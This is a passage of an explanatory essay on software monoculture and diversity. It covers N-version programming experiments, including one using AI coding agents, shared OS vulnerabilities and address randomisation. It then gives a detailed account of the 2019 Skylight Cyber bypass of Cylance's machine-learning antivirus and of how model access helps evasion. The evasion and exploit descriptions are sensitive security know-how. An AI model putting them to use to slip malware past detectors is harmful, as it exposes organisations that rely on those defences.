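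The recommendation depends on configuration attacks being the most common kind, which the participants believed but had no data on. They suggested that the NSA could check. They considered only desktop computers, not servers or the network. Even so, theirs is the best argument for uniformity from this period, because it concedes the danger that Geer described and proposes a remedy. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) repeated the conclusion for a wider readership. It says that the conventional view of monocultures "oversimplifies and misleads", and that a monoculture combined with automated diversity is a sensible defence.

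### Attackers who need one machine and attackers who need all

Specifying how many machines an attacker has to reach resolves much of the disagreement. Halvar Flake, a researcher who wrote exploits, made this point most sharply in December 2005. He was siding with another security researcher, Tom Ptacek, who had argued against a new article by Geer, apparently the one about infections in a company of 5,000 users. Flake's words survive in *Thoughts on Monoculture* (2005), a TaoSecurity blog post that quotes them to disagree with them. A short summary on G5 Cyber Security's blog credits him with the opposite opinion.

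Flake, writing as an attacker, welcomed software diversity ("Joy. Please diversify!"). He imagined an organisation that keeps copies of a valuable file, such as a program's source code, on a few randomly chosen computers. If the computers all run the same operating system, the attacker needs an exploit for that system. If they run different ones, an exploit for any of them will do, so the attacker can pick the weakest.

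TaoSecurity replied that Flake had considered only theft. If all the organisation's computers run the same system, a worm that wipes hard disks can destroy every copy of the file with a single exploit. Some copies survive if the computers run several systems.

A small calculation shows that both are right. Suppose the organisation keeps three copies of the file on three computers, and the attacker has a 10% chance of having a working exploit for any given operating system. If all three computers run the same system, he has a 10% chance of stealing the file and a 10% chance of destroying every copy. If each runs a different system and the chances are independent, his chance of stealing the file rises to about 27% and his chance of destroying every copy falls to 0.1%, the same pattern as in the ten-design example.

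Flake's result depends on there being copies of the file on different systems. If the organisation kept the file on one computer, the thief would need an exploit for that computer's system, whatever the other computers ran. The organisation makes more copies in case one is destroyed, but putting them on different systems gives a thief more ways in.

Schneier's third criticism was that a mixed network is less secure because it is roughly as secure as its weakest part. The distinction also shows that this is true only when the attacker needs just one part. One of his blog readers gave the example of early twin-engine aeroplanes that could not stay in the air on one engine, so the second engine doubled the chance of a crash. If a plane can fly on either engine, the second one makes it safer. A company's network can resemble both kinds of plane, because one compromised machine may be enough to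 leak its secrets, while any surviving machine can keep the business running.

Charney had nearly drawn this distinction in the debate. As a prosecutor he had handled attacks on the secrecy of data, the accuracy of data and the availability of systems, and he considered monoculture largely irrelevant to the first two. Spies want to stay in a system unnoticed for a long time, not bring down thousands of machines. Nearly all of his opponents' examples, from Nimda to Witty, were attacks on availability.

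| What the attacker wants | Machines he must reach | Which arrangement hinders him more |
|---|---|---|
| To steal a file with copies on several machines | Any one of them | Uniform |
| To enter a group of machines that trust one another | Any one of them | Uniform |
| To exploit a careless setting | Any one that has it | Uniform, if experts chose the settings |
| To spread a worm through a software flaw | As many as possible | Mixed |
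| To destroy all copies of a file or stop a whole service | All of them | Mixed |
| To flood the internet with traffic | A small fraction | Neither, with any practical number of systems |

Different rows have mattered most at different times. A reader of Securosis observed in 2010 that criminals usually want to use the machines they break into or copy the data on them, and neither requires disabling the machines. He thought uniform systems were slightly safer against data theft. He expected the dangers of monoculture to return in a war, when an enemy would try to destroy a country's infrastructure. The quiet years that reassured Securosis are therefore weak evidence about the risk in wartime.

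An organisation can also limit widespread damage while running the same software everywhere. In the comments on Schneier's *Monocultures and Operating Systems* (2005), a reader imagined a company with 1,000 computers that wanted no more than 100 of the same kind on one network. It could support ten operating systems, or it could keep one and divide the computers among ten smaller networks with firewalls between them. The second plan is easier, but it works only if an attacker cannot get through the firewalls. Firewalls can share a flaw too, and the Witty worm had recently exploited one.

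Geer himself later described the choice as a trade-off. In 2005 he wrote that an organisation could either embrace uniformity, because consistent machines allow consistent risk management, or flee from it to survive. In *The Evolution of Security* (ACM Queue, 2007), he compared the two conditions. When all machines are alike, an organisation may be able to automate their management and so protect them all, but that protection has to be flawless because the machines will fail together. When the machines differ, they are harder to manage, but no single attack can reach them all and the protection of each can be imperfect.

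Geer thought an organisation should tolerate some failures, because past some point further protection costs more than the failures it prevents. He likened the choice to hardening steel, which can make the metal tough, so that it dents but does not break, or brittle, so that it shows no dents until it shatters. Tough steel corresponds to an organisation that accepts frequent small failures to avoid a rare total one.

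Geer looked to honeybees for the right amount of variety. A honeybee queen mates with about 12 males, at some risk to herself, so her workers belong to several genetic groups. In an experiment he cited, colonies with one father and colonies with many were equally likely to become infected, but more workers survived in the mixed colonies. He inferred, while admitting that this was speculative, that a company should accept moderate variety among its computers and keep a common protocol between them, as bees keep common chemical signals. In the bee colonies, unlike in Flake's organisation, variety did not make infection more likely.

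## How far diverse software fails independently

The ten-design example and the calculation about Flake's file both assumed that different systems fail independently. If they do not, diversity can still help, but much less.

Two designs that each fail 1% of the time, like the servers in the earlier example, fail together 0.01% of the time if their failures are independent. If a tenth of each design's failures instead have a cause that disables both at once, such as an error in a standard that both teams followed, that cause alone makes them fail together 0.1% of the time. The remaining failures, which affect each design 0.9% of the time, coincide by chance about 0.008% of the time. Both designs therefore fail together about 0.11% of the time, which is about eleven times the rate for independent failures but only about a ninth of the failure rate of a single design.

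Assuming that two designs fail independently underestimates joint failures by a larger factor as the designs become more reliable. If each fails 0.01% of the time and a tenth of those failures still have a shared cause, both fail together about a thousand times as often as independence predicts.

Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent at the reliability life-critical software needs. Joint failures would have to be so rare that no practical number of tests could show how often they occur.

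### Twenty-seven versions of one program

N-version programming relies on different versions of a program failing independently. Several teams write the program from the same specification without consulting each other, all the versions run on every input, and the system uses the majority output. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways used two for signals around Gothenburg.

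Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides, from simulated radar reflections, whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students could use any reference books but not discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

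Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures at the programs' individual rates would have produced only about 127 such inputs, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

In Knight and Leveson's counts, a single version failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, and two versions picked at random failed together on about 13. If the versions had failed independently, that figure would have been about 0.4, so assuming independence overstates the benefit of a second version by a factor of more than 30. Even so, the pair failed together about 54 times less often than one version failed alone.

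Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle between them, and forgot that the angle can be either 0 or 180 degrees. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and a second version fail 37 times, and every input that made the second version fail also made the first fail.

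About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found occurred in two or more programs. In their preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities. The student with the most experience of similar software made several of the shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are difficult for everyone. Another possibility was that ordinary testing catches the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already tested and improved.

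The experiment covered one small task, and the longest program had 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson recommended waiting for more evidence before using the method where lives were at risk, but they did not conclude that it never works. Some of its proponents attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, where they complained of inaccurate statements about their work.

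### The same task given to AI coding agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They gave the original specification to five coding tools running 23 language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and asked for a program in each of three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 opening tests.

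On the million inputs that followed, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The expected number is that high mainly because one program failed on 10,469 inputs, so its failures would often coincide with others by chance. Among the 13 programs written in Pascal, there were 419 joint failures, compared with about three expected under independence.

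Most of the faulty programs made the same geometry mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can contain them if they form a long, flat triangle.

Ron and colleagues also measured how similarly the programs failed, using a correlation that equals 1 when two programs fail on exactly the same inputs and is near 0 when their failures barely overlap. They could calculate it only for pairs in which both programs had failed at least once. The correlation was exactly 1 for 65% of such pairs from the same coding tool and 55% of those from different tools. Using a second vendor's tool therefore made only a modest difference, and the number of vendors or programming languages is a poor measure of diversity.

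They then formed every possible group of three programs and took the majority output. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and they called this the strongest evidence to date that the method is useful with coding agents. But the one very poor program produced more than half of all the failures, and any two better programs could outvote it. The share with no failures rose only from 56% of single programs to 68% of groups. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, almost certainly because at least two of their three programs contained the mistake about the circle, and voting can't remove a fault that the majority shares.

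Both experiments used the same specification, and The Shape of Code reported no known published study of how much a shared specification contributes to shared mistakes. Both also used random inputs. If random testing hits a flaw 419 times in a million, an attacker who chooses his inputs can still trigger it every time. For security, whether two systems share any exploitable flaw therefore matters more than how often they fail together by chance.

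### Flaws shared between operating systems

Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2011), in *OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance*, looked for flaws shared by different operating systems. They examined 1,887 vulnerabilities in 11 server systems from 1994 to September 2010, using the US government's National Vulnerability Database, which lists the products each vulnerability affects. For each of the 55 possible pairs of systems, they counted the vulnerabilities that affected both.

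They also considered how the owner had set up the machine. A server with all its usual applications has the most flaws. If the owner removes the applications and locks the machine in a room, so that an attacker can reach it only through the network, many of the flaws no longer matter. These two steps cut the number of shared vulnerabilities by 56% on average.

| Pair of systems | All shared vulnerabilities | Shared vulnerabilities on a stripped-down, locked-away server |
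|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 and Windows 2003 | 253 | 81 |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD | 53 | 32 |
| Debian and Red Hat (both Linux) | 61 | 11 |
| Solaris and Red Hat | 13 | 4 |
| OpenBSD and Windows 2003 | 2 | 2 |
| Debian and Windows 2003 | 0 | 0 |

Systems descended from the same code shared many vulnerabilities, while unrelated systems shared few. In the stripped-down setting, more than half of the 55 pairs shared at most one. The two versions of Linux shared fewer than Garcia and colleagues had expected, because each distributor modifies the core of the system and the software around it.

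To test whether an owner could have used such figures in advance, Garcia and colleagues chose four systems using data up to 2005 and checked them against the vulnerabilities of 2006 to 2010. They considered a service that runs on four machines and works correctly as long as an attacker controls no more than one. Four copies of Debian would have had nine vulnerabilities, each present on all four machines. A mixture of Windows 2003, Solaris, Debian and OpenBSD would have had one vulnerability that affected two of the machines. One shared vulnerability is enough to defeat the service, but the mixture would have given an attacker one instead of nine.

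Garcia, Bessani and colleagues pointed out in an updated study, *Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (2013), that the vendor may patch the first flaw while an attacker looks for the second one he needs.

Three flaws affected far more systems than the rest. Two of them, one in software that looks up internet names and one in software that assigns network addresses, each affected six of the 11 systems. The third, a weakness in the design of TCP, affected nine. This supports Birman and Schneider's decision to count technical standards as monocultures, and Wysopal's objection about TCP/IP.

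Studies of other kinds of software have had mixed results. Garcia and colleagues describe research on four database products in which a few bugs affected two products and none affected more. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014), a survey, cites an analysis of 6,000 vulnerabilities from 2007 which concluded that the existing variety of commercial and free software helps in building systems that tolerate attacks. But an analysis of 2,356 security notices from 2000 to 2010 found that 21% concerned more than one vendor. Garcia and colleagues replied that these notices cover all kinds of products, many of which matter little to a server.

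Their own counts are of reported vulnerabilities, not successful attacks. The counts overstate the danger if two systems have the same vulnerability but need different exploits, and understate it if someone reported a flaw in one system without checking the others. The updated data end in 2011, so the figures for particular pairs are little evidence about current versions.

### How address randomisation works

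Artificial diversity, which the Air Force workshop recommended, usually takes the form of address-space randomisation, the technique behind Windows Vista's varied memory layout.

A running program keeps its instructions, the libraries it uses and its working data in separate regions of memory, and every position in memory has a numbered address. Without randomisation, the operating system puts each region at the same address on every machine. When one part of the program calls another, the program stores the address to return to in a region called the stack.

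Many exploits overwrite that return address. The attacker sends more data than the program has set aside room for, and the excess overwrites the stored address with one he chose, such as the address of a library function that starts other programs. When the program tries to return, it runs the code at that address instead. The attacker can find the right address on his own copy because it is the same on every copy.

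With randomisation, the operating system moves the memory regions by a random amount, for example each time the machine or the program starts. It adjusts the program's own references to match, so the program works as before. But the attacker's data still contain the old address. The program jumps to that address, which now holds nothing or something other than the instructions the attacker expected, and usually crashes.

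The protection depends on the attacker not guessing the new address. If there are 65,536 equally likely addresses, an attacker who sends one exploit to each of a million machines takes control of about 15 instead of all million. That would be an excellent defense against a worm, but a weaker one against an attacker who needs only one machine, like the thief in Flake's example.

An attacker can also try the same machine repeatedly. If a server restarts after every crash with the same memory arrangement, he needs about 33,000 attempts on average, which takes 33 seconds at a thousand attempts a second. Choosing a new arrangement after each crash only doubles the average. Hovav Shacham and colleagues found in 2004 that randomisation delayed an attacker by only minutes on 32-bit computers, which had too few possible positions. With 268 million positions, the same attacker would need about 37 hours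 and would cause more than 100 million crashes, which the owner could notice.

An attacker does not have to guess addresses if a second flaw lets him read one from the program's memory. Once he knows where one function in a library is, he can calculate where the others are, because randomisation moves the whole library as a unit. Garcia and colleagues recount that Roeder and Schneider proposed limiting how long such knowledge is useful by periodically restarting each server with a newly randomised version of its software.

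Randomisation does not protect against flaws that do not depend on memory addresses, such as a weak password or an error in file permissions. It also does not change a learned detector's verdicts, because two copies of the same model perform the same calculation and give a file the same score even if they are at different addresses. To make their verdicts differ, a vendor would have to vary the models.

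### Diversity in a whole network

Even if two products share no flaws, adding the second can make a network less secure. In *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues (2021) simulated attacks in which an intruder breaks into one machine on a network and then moves to others. They modelled applications, library functions and operating-system functions separately, and included the calls and communication between them. They found that diversity does not necessarily improve the security of the whole network, and that the effect depends on how vulnerable the additional versions are.

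Suppose 1,000 machines run the same product and an attacker has a 5% chance of having an exploit for it, so the expected loss is 50 machines. The owner then moves half of them to a different product, for which the chance is 30%. The expected loss rises to 175 machines. If the two chances are independent, the chance of losing at least some machines rises from 5% to about 34%, while the chance of losing all of them falls from 5% to 1.5%.

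Chen and colleagues also found that assuming independent vulnerabilities overstates the effort an attacker needs, which agrees with the experiments on separately written programs. More diversity improved security against an attacker of fixed ability, as long as there were always some vulnerabilities the attacker could not exploit. When diversity helped, varying applications, libraries and operating systems together worked better than varying only one.

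But their two most effective defences were to have fewer vulnerabilities, or keep exploits out of attackers' hands, and to block every function call and connection that the owner had not explicitly authorised. Neither defence involved diversity, which supports Schneier's later view of where to spend effort first.

The Air Force report had criticised the lack of any way to measure diversity. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Dynamic Network Diversity* (Chen, Cam and Xu, 2021) proposed measuring its effects instead. The measures include how long an attacker takes to defeat the owner's purpose, how many additional exploits he has to obtain, how much damage he can do at worst, and how vulnerable the software can be before the defence fails. These are more useful to an owner than a count of different products, but calculating them requires assumptions about the attacker.

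In Chen and colleagues' simulation, the network's owner could also change which version each machine ran. Changing versions on a schedule improved security only if he did it often and across much of the network, which was expensive. Changing them in response to detected attacks slowed the attacker more than any other strategy they tried. They caution that these findings come from particular parameter settings and may not hold universally. Responding to an attack also requires the owner to notice it, and he may not if the attacker has deceived his detector.

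## The 2019 bypass of Cylance's antivirus

In July 2019 two researchers at Skylight Cyber, a security firm in Sydney, found one alteration that got most of the malware they tried past Cylance's antivirus. BlackBerry had bought Cylance that year for $1.4 billion, according to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019). Cylance relied on machine learning more than its larger competitors did and shipped its trained model to customers inside the product.

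### What Cylance claimed for its product

Cylance's main selling point was that its detector recognised malware nobody had seen before. The company wrote that artificial intelligence "can truly predict attacks by weeks, months, or even years" (quoted in Loeb, 2019, *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*), and called this its "Predictive Advantage".

Cylance supported the claim with tests. Its *Real World AV Testing with Integrity* (2017) describes a trial in which the testing institute AV-TEST froze several products for seven days, disconnected them from the internet and gave them 100 new malware samples. Cylance's product detected over 97% of them. The best competitor detected 67%, and five competitors averaged 42%.

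A second test, SE Labs' *Predictive Malware Response Test* (2018), covered years instead of days. SE Labs ran a version of the product with a model from May 2015, without updates, against 45 malicious files that had appeared since. The files came from nine families, including those used in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017. The model was on average 25 months older than the threats, and it stopped 43 of them. It raised no false alarms on 50 popular applications and 50 popular websites. Cylance sponsored the test and chose the models, but SE Labs collected the malware independently and got similar results with three later models.

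SE Labs measured how well the model recognised unfamiliar malware, using files as criminals had released them, without changes designed to get past Cylance. The results are therefore good evidence for the claim about new malware, but they don't show how well the model resists evasion. If a model works for two years without an update, an attacker also has two years to exploit any weakness he finds in it. Ryan Permeh, Cylance's founder and chief scientist, told Vice that the company retrained its models only about every six months, and that customers needed to update only if they wanted the latest improvements.

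### Why Skylight Cyber chose it

Cylance's antivirus was once hard for researchers to get. Two testing organisations, AV-Comparatives and MRG Effitas (2016), tried to buy a licence for the business edition, CylancePROTECT, through dealers in Italy and Austria, but neither dealer could get one, so they had to use a third party's licence. In November 2018, Cylance (2018) began selling a home edition, Cylance Smart Antivirus, on Amazon as an immediate download.

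Adi Ashkenazy, Skylight's chief executive, did the research with his colleague Shahar Zini. He told SearchSecurity that they wanted to test a respected vendor that relied purely on AI (*Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*). Symantec and Trend Micro, by contrast, combined AI with older methods. The researchers also tried to get CrowdStrike's product, but it was harder to obtain than Cylance's, which was "easy to download".

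"Pure AI" was an exaggeration. Permeh told Vice that the product also used signatures and hand-written rules, although the learned model took precedence over them.

### What an installed copy revealed

Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how the researchers began with the product's log, which recorded a score for each file when they switched on detailed logging. By testing harmless and malicious files, they worked out that scores ran from −1000 for the most malicious to +1000 for the most harmless. In Anderson and Roth's detector, by contrast, a high score indicates a malicious file.

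The researchers then ran the product's scoring software on files of their choice and watched the calculation. Cylance had encrypted the model and made the program's code hard to read, but the product has to decrypt the model to use it, so the researchers had what they needed on their own machine. Patent filings and public talks by the company filled some gaps. Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that the analysis, bypass and write-up took about a week in total.

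A week is a very short time to spend studying a product that many organisations used. That figure is only one team's estimate, and Skylight's researchers had long experience of getting past antivirus programs, though little of machine learning. They described themselves as "not even power users" of AI.

### How the detector scored a file

Cylance's detector, like Anderson and Roth's, examined a file without running it, using properties such as the file's internal sections, the date recorded in it and the functions it imported. The software compared each property with known values, and each match raised or lowered the values of one or more of 7,000 features.

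A small neural network turned the features into a score. It calculated 256 weighted sums of the 7,000 features, then 256 weighted sums of those results, and finally a single weighted sum. After each stage it applied a function that squeezes values into a fixed range. The final result lay between −1 and +1, and the log showed it multiplied by 1,000. An ordinary network with two intermediate layers does the same calculation, though Skylight guessed that Cylance had approximated a larger network this way. A network of this size has about 1.9 million weights, few enough to run quickly on an office computer.

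Permeh told Vice that the model used 4 million features, far more than 7,000. Both numbers may be right if, as Skylight suspected, Cylance started with a much larger set and kept the 7,000 most informative.

A separate list of exceptions could override the network. It described a few dozen families of programs by their typical features and marked each family as safe or harmful. If a file was similar enough to a family on the list, the product used that family's label. Skylight suspected that Cylance's engineers had added the list under time pressure, to correct false alarms and missed malware without retraining the network.

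### How text from a game outweighed the evidence of harm

The researchers first considered disguising malware as one of the programs on the exceptions list. They gave up the idea because the comparison used thousands of features, some of them very hard to change. They looked instead for a small group of features that strongly affected the network's score and were easy for an attacker to change.

Many of the network's features depended on whether the file contained particular pieces of readable text, which an attacker can add without affecting the program. Changing a program's structure is much harder, and the work differs from one program to the next.

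Skylight chose which text to try after seeing that one entry in the exceptions list had the name of a popular online game. The researchers guessed that Cylance had made the exception after false alarms and had later retrained the network to accept the game's files. If so, the network might have learned to treat text from the game as strong evidence that a file was harmless. When the researchers added such text to a malicious file, the file's score rose almost to the maximum. The file still contained all the evidence of harm, but the added text had a greater effect on the score.

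The network itself produced the high scores, so Cylance could not have repaired the product just by deleting the exceptions list, which had only given the researchers a clue. Press accounts nevertheless tended to blame the list. SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution*, for example, attributed the bias to programmers who had exempted the game. Skylight did not establish why the network scored the game so highly. Permeh accepted the general explanation when he told Vice it was "entirely possible that we overestimated the goodness" of some attributes of harmless files.

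### What the success rates measure

In Skylight's best-known test, the researchers changed one byte of Mimikatz, a tool that attackers use to steal Windows passwords. Cylance's product still recognised the file as malicious and scored it at −852. After they added the text, the score rose to +999. Vice reported another run in which Mimikatz went from −799 to +998, and a smaller change for WannaCry, from −1000 to +545. All the files with added text passed, but WannaCry's lower score suggests that the text had more evidence of harm to outweigh.

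The researchers then tried more malware, and published accounts give several different success rates. Some come from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US government-sponsored body that publishes warnings about software flaws. It summarised the case on 1 August in vulnerability note VU#489481, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019).

| Success rate | What it measures | Source |
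|---|---|---|
| 100% | Altered samples of the ten most common malware programs of May 2019 that passed | Skylight Cyber |
| About 84% | Altered files that passed, out of 384 malicious files from online collections | Vice |
| 88.54% | The same 384 files with a stronger variant of the alteration | Skylight Cyber |
| "Approximately 85%" | The success rate others had reported, without a new test | CERT/CC |
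| 50% | Cylance's own internal test, on samples it did not publish | CERT/CC |

The top-ten list came from the non-profit Center for Internet Security. Ten files are too few to estimate a rate precisely. A detector that caught a fifth of such altered files would still miss all ten about 11% of the time.

Most of the differences among the other figures come from rounding or from reports describing different variants of the bypass. The stronger variant got 340 of the 384 files past the detector, which some reports gave as "almost 90 percent". SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* gave the simpler variant's rate as "over 83%", which agrees with Vice's 84% if 321 or 322 files passed. In that case, the stronger variant got only 18 or 19 more files through. CERT/CC's 85% is probably a rounded version of the lower rate.

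Cylance's 50% is harder to reconcile with the rest. The company may have used different malware or different text, or it may have counted a file as stopped if another part of the product caught it. Without the samples and the method, nobody outside Cylance can tell which. CERT/CC did not try to resolve the discrepancy, because it judged that an attacker would need little effort at either rate. An attacker with a copy of the product can test the altered files first and use only those it fails to detect.

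Skylight chose all the samples in its tests, and the 384 files were not a random selection of the malware that Cylance's customers encountered, so 84% is not an estimate of how many real attacks would have succeeded. The change in the scores is more informative than the exact rate. The files averaged −920 before the alteration and +630 after it, so most went from strongly malicious scores to strongly benign ones. The stronger variant raised the average to about +750.

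### Whether the bypass was universal

On the day Skylight published, BlackBerry Cylance (2019) confirmed that an attacker could use the issue to bypass the product's anti-malware component and promised an automatic fix within days. In a fuller statement three days later, on 21 July, BlackBerry Cylance (2019) disputed Skylight's description, denying that the bypass was universal and calling it a way around "one of the anti-malware components" in certain circumstances.

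Whether the bypass was universal depends partly on its success rate. If a universal bypass is one alteration that makes a detector pass most harmful files, Skylight's figure of 84% is enough and Cylance's figure of 50% falls just short. Neither figure shows that the bypass works on every file, and Skylight claimed success only for "almost any malicious executable".

Cylance also made a valid point about components, because the researchers had deceived only the learned detector. The company's statement listed other defences in CylancePROTECT, including memory protection and script control, which might stop malware after it starts to run. But Skylight had run altered malware on virtual machines (simulated computers) with Cylance's product active, and the product did not stop it. The researchers did not say how many files they ran, and Cylance gave no example of an altered file that its other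 defences had caught.

### Publication without notice

Security researchers usually tell a vendor about a flaw privately and give it time to prepare a patch before they publish. Skylight went to Vice first. Loeb called this "completely irresponsible" and thought Skylight had lost its credibility as a result. He added that advance notice protects researchers from suspicion that they want to profit from a fall in the vendor's share price, though he offered no evidence that Skylight had such a motive. Cylance ended its own statement by encouraging researchers to contact it directly.

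Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that he and Zini "did not consider this to be a software vulnerability". They saw the bypass as a property of pure AI defence, and Cylance happened to be the product they tested. Their view has some merit, since no single faulty line of code caused the wrong verdicts. But the practical reason to notify a vendor is that customers are exposed until it can act, and that applies equally when a detector can be bypassed. CERT/CC did treat the bypass as a vulnerability, although its note lists no CVE number, the identifier that public catalogues give to individual software flaws.

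As precautions, the researchers withheld the name of the game and the text, and they gave Cylance the technical details after publication. Their account of the method was still detailed enough for a skilled reader to follow.

### The repair

Cylance described a three-part fix. It changed the software that reads files to detect tampering with features and keep that tampering from affecting the score. It strengthened the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight, and it removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

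Ashkenazy expected a proper repair to take longer than Permeh did. He thought Cylance could quickly block the particular text, but that attackers would easily get around the block. To remove the bias, the company would have to rely much less on text, retrain the model and check it thoroughly. He also pointed out to Vice that the bias existed because the product had been raising false alarms on games. If Cylance removed the features that made games look safe, it risked bringing those alarms back.

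By 21 July, three days after publication, Cylance had repaired only the scoring it did on its own servers, though many accounts date the patch to that day. It promised a new version of the software for customers' computers "in the next few days". By 1 August, CERT/CC had written that any affected product that had connected to Cylance since 21 July should have installed the patch without the user noticing. Cylance told CERT/CC that it had "fully remediated" the vulnerability. On 2 August, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, in *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019), urged administrators to read CERT/CC's note and Cylance's statement.

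On 7 September, however, Skylight reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition. Cylance had told the researchers that it had fixed the business edition, a claim they could not check. The same day, they presented their work at a conference in Sydney and published the name of the game and the text they had held back in July, even though home users were, by their own account, still exposed. Skylight's earlier restraint counts for less after that decision. Cylance had by then left those users without a working fix for seven weeks.

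The business edition did better in a test that Cylance requested. SE Labs altered common malware with the researchers' technique and others that attackers might try. According to BlackBerry Cylance's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019), the latest version of CylancePROTECT detected every variation. Cylance did not say how many variations there were. The result is reasonable evidence that the repair stopped the original bypass, but weaker evidence that the product would detect malware altered in ways SE Labs did not try.

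Dell's Threat Defense antivirus may have had the same flaw. On 14 August Dell released a version that corrected a fault in how the software read program files, which had allowed a "bypass of the local scoring engine". A new model followed on 18 September with "extra anti-tampering features". Its version number, 1540, is consistent with the numbering SE Labs had listed for Cylance's product, whose February 2018 version was 1460. This suggests that Dell was using Cylance's engine. If so, Dell's customers relied on the same detector as Cylance's customers under a different name, much as 25 Symantec products had shared an engine in 2016.

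Dell's September update reanalysed files that the old model had marked as unsafe or abnormal, but it did not rescore files that the old model had marked as safe. A malicious file that had already passed would therefore have kept its safe verdict.

### Why CERT/CC expected more weaknesses

CERT/CC believed the patch would stop Skylight's particular text and make similar bypasses harder to find. But it did not expect "an easy solution", because it saw the bypass as an example of a common weakness in machine learning, in which a model relies too much on specific details of its input.

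CERT/CC expected further bypasses mainly because of the number of features that attackers could still change. Cylance had removed the features "most susceptible to tampering", but CERT/CC thought that those left "almost certainly" gave attackers enough freedom to evade the detector. It based this view on the similarity between Cylance's neural network and networks for recognising faces or guiding self-driving cars, which researchers had repeatedly deceived.

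CERT/CC acknowledged a weak point in the comparison. An attacker can slightly alter almost any part of a photograph, but an altered program still has to run. CERT/CC knew of some evidence that deception remained easy for network traffic, which also has to follow strict rules, but of no public evidence about whether the structure of files limits an attacker. "Almost certainly" was therefore a strong conclusion to draw from other fields. Skylight's result gives it some support, because the researchers found a large part of a program file that they could change freely.

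CERT/CC also expected that Skylight's way of finding manipulable features would work on other security products that use machine learning. Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that products from Deep Instinct and Endgame might be vulnerable to the same process, though probably not to the same alteration, and that Symantec and Trend Micro did not depend enough on AI to be at risk. Skylight had tested none of them. In Mello's collection of industry reactions, *When machine learning is hacked*, Hyrum Anderson, Endgame's chief scientist and co-author of the EMBER detector, said that signatures were still better than machine learning at detecting known malware and that products should use both. He did not discuss his own product's exposure. CERT/CC likewise advised customers and developers not to depend on a machine-learning detector alone.

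### What became of the product

The case is now a standard example of an attack on a learned detector. The AI Vulnerability Database lists it as AVID-2023-V004 (2023), with both the business and home editions affected. Neither CERT/CC nor Cylance mentioned any criminal use of the bypass.

AV-TEST gave the home edition 4.5 out of 6 for protection in June 2020, but only 2.5 in August and October. Its score for the business edition fell from 4.5 to 3 over the same months. The lower scores show that the product had lost the lead over its competitors that Cylance had claimed in 2017, but not whether Skylight's bypass still worked, because the tests used ordinary malware. BlackBerry later stopped taking new orders for the home edition through Cylance's online shop, according to its *Cylance Smart Antivirus Support* page.

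BlackBerry agreed in December 2024 to sell the Cylance business to the security company Arctic Wolf. The law firm MoFo (2024), which advised BlackBerry, gave the price as $160 million in cash, before adjustments, and about 5.5 million Arctic Wolf shares. The cash was about a ninth of what BlackBerry had paid for Cylance in 2019. Nothing in the terms connects this fall in value to the bypass, which was more than five years old by the time of the agreement. Arctic Wolf and BlackBerry (2025) announced on 3 February 2025 that the sale was complete. Arctic Wolf built Cylance's technology into a new product range, Aurora Endpoint Security, which includes Aurora Protect.

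## What an attacker gains by holding a copy of the detector

If Cylance's detector had run only on the company's servers, Skylight's researchers would have had to submit every trial file to the company they were trying to deceive.

### Four degrees of access

An attacker with the full model has all its weights and knows which features it measures. If the model is a neural network, he can calculate its gradient, which lists how much a slight change in each input would change the score. He can then start with the changes that lower the score most, instead of guessing. Decision trees like those in Anderson and Roth's detector have no useful gradient, because their scores change in jumps, but he can still read the tests in each tree.

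A sealed copy of a detector is one that the attacker can run as often as he likes but cannot see inside. An antivirus product on a home computer is a sealed copy until somebody reverse-engineers it, as Skylight did with Cylance's.

An attacker who queries a detector on the vendor's server learns much more if the answers include a score. Suppose a malicious file scores 0.95 and the threshold is 0.871. If a change lowers the score to 0.93, an attacker who sees scores knows that the change helped and can keep it and add another. An attacker who sees only verdicts gets "malicious" both times and may discard the change.

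| Access | What the attacker can learn | What the vendor can see |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | Which features count, how much, and which changes would lower the score most | Nothing |
| Sealed copy | The answer for any number of files, but not the reasons | Nothing, if the copy works offline |
| Remote queries with scores | Whether each change helps, and by how much | Every file he submits |
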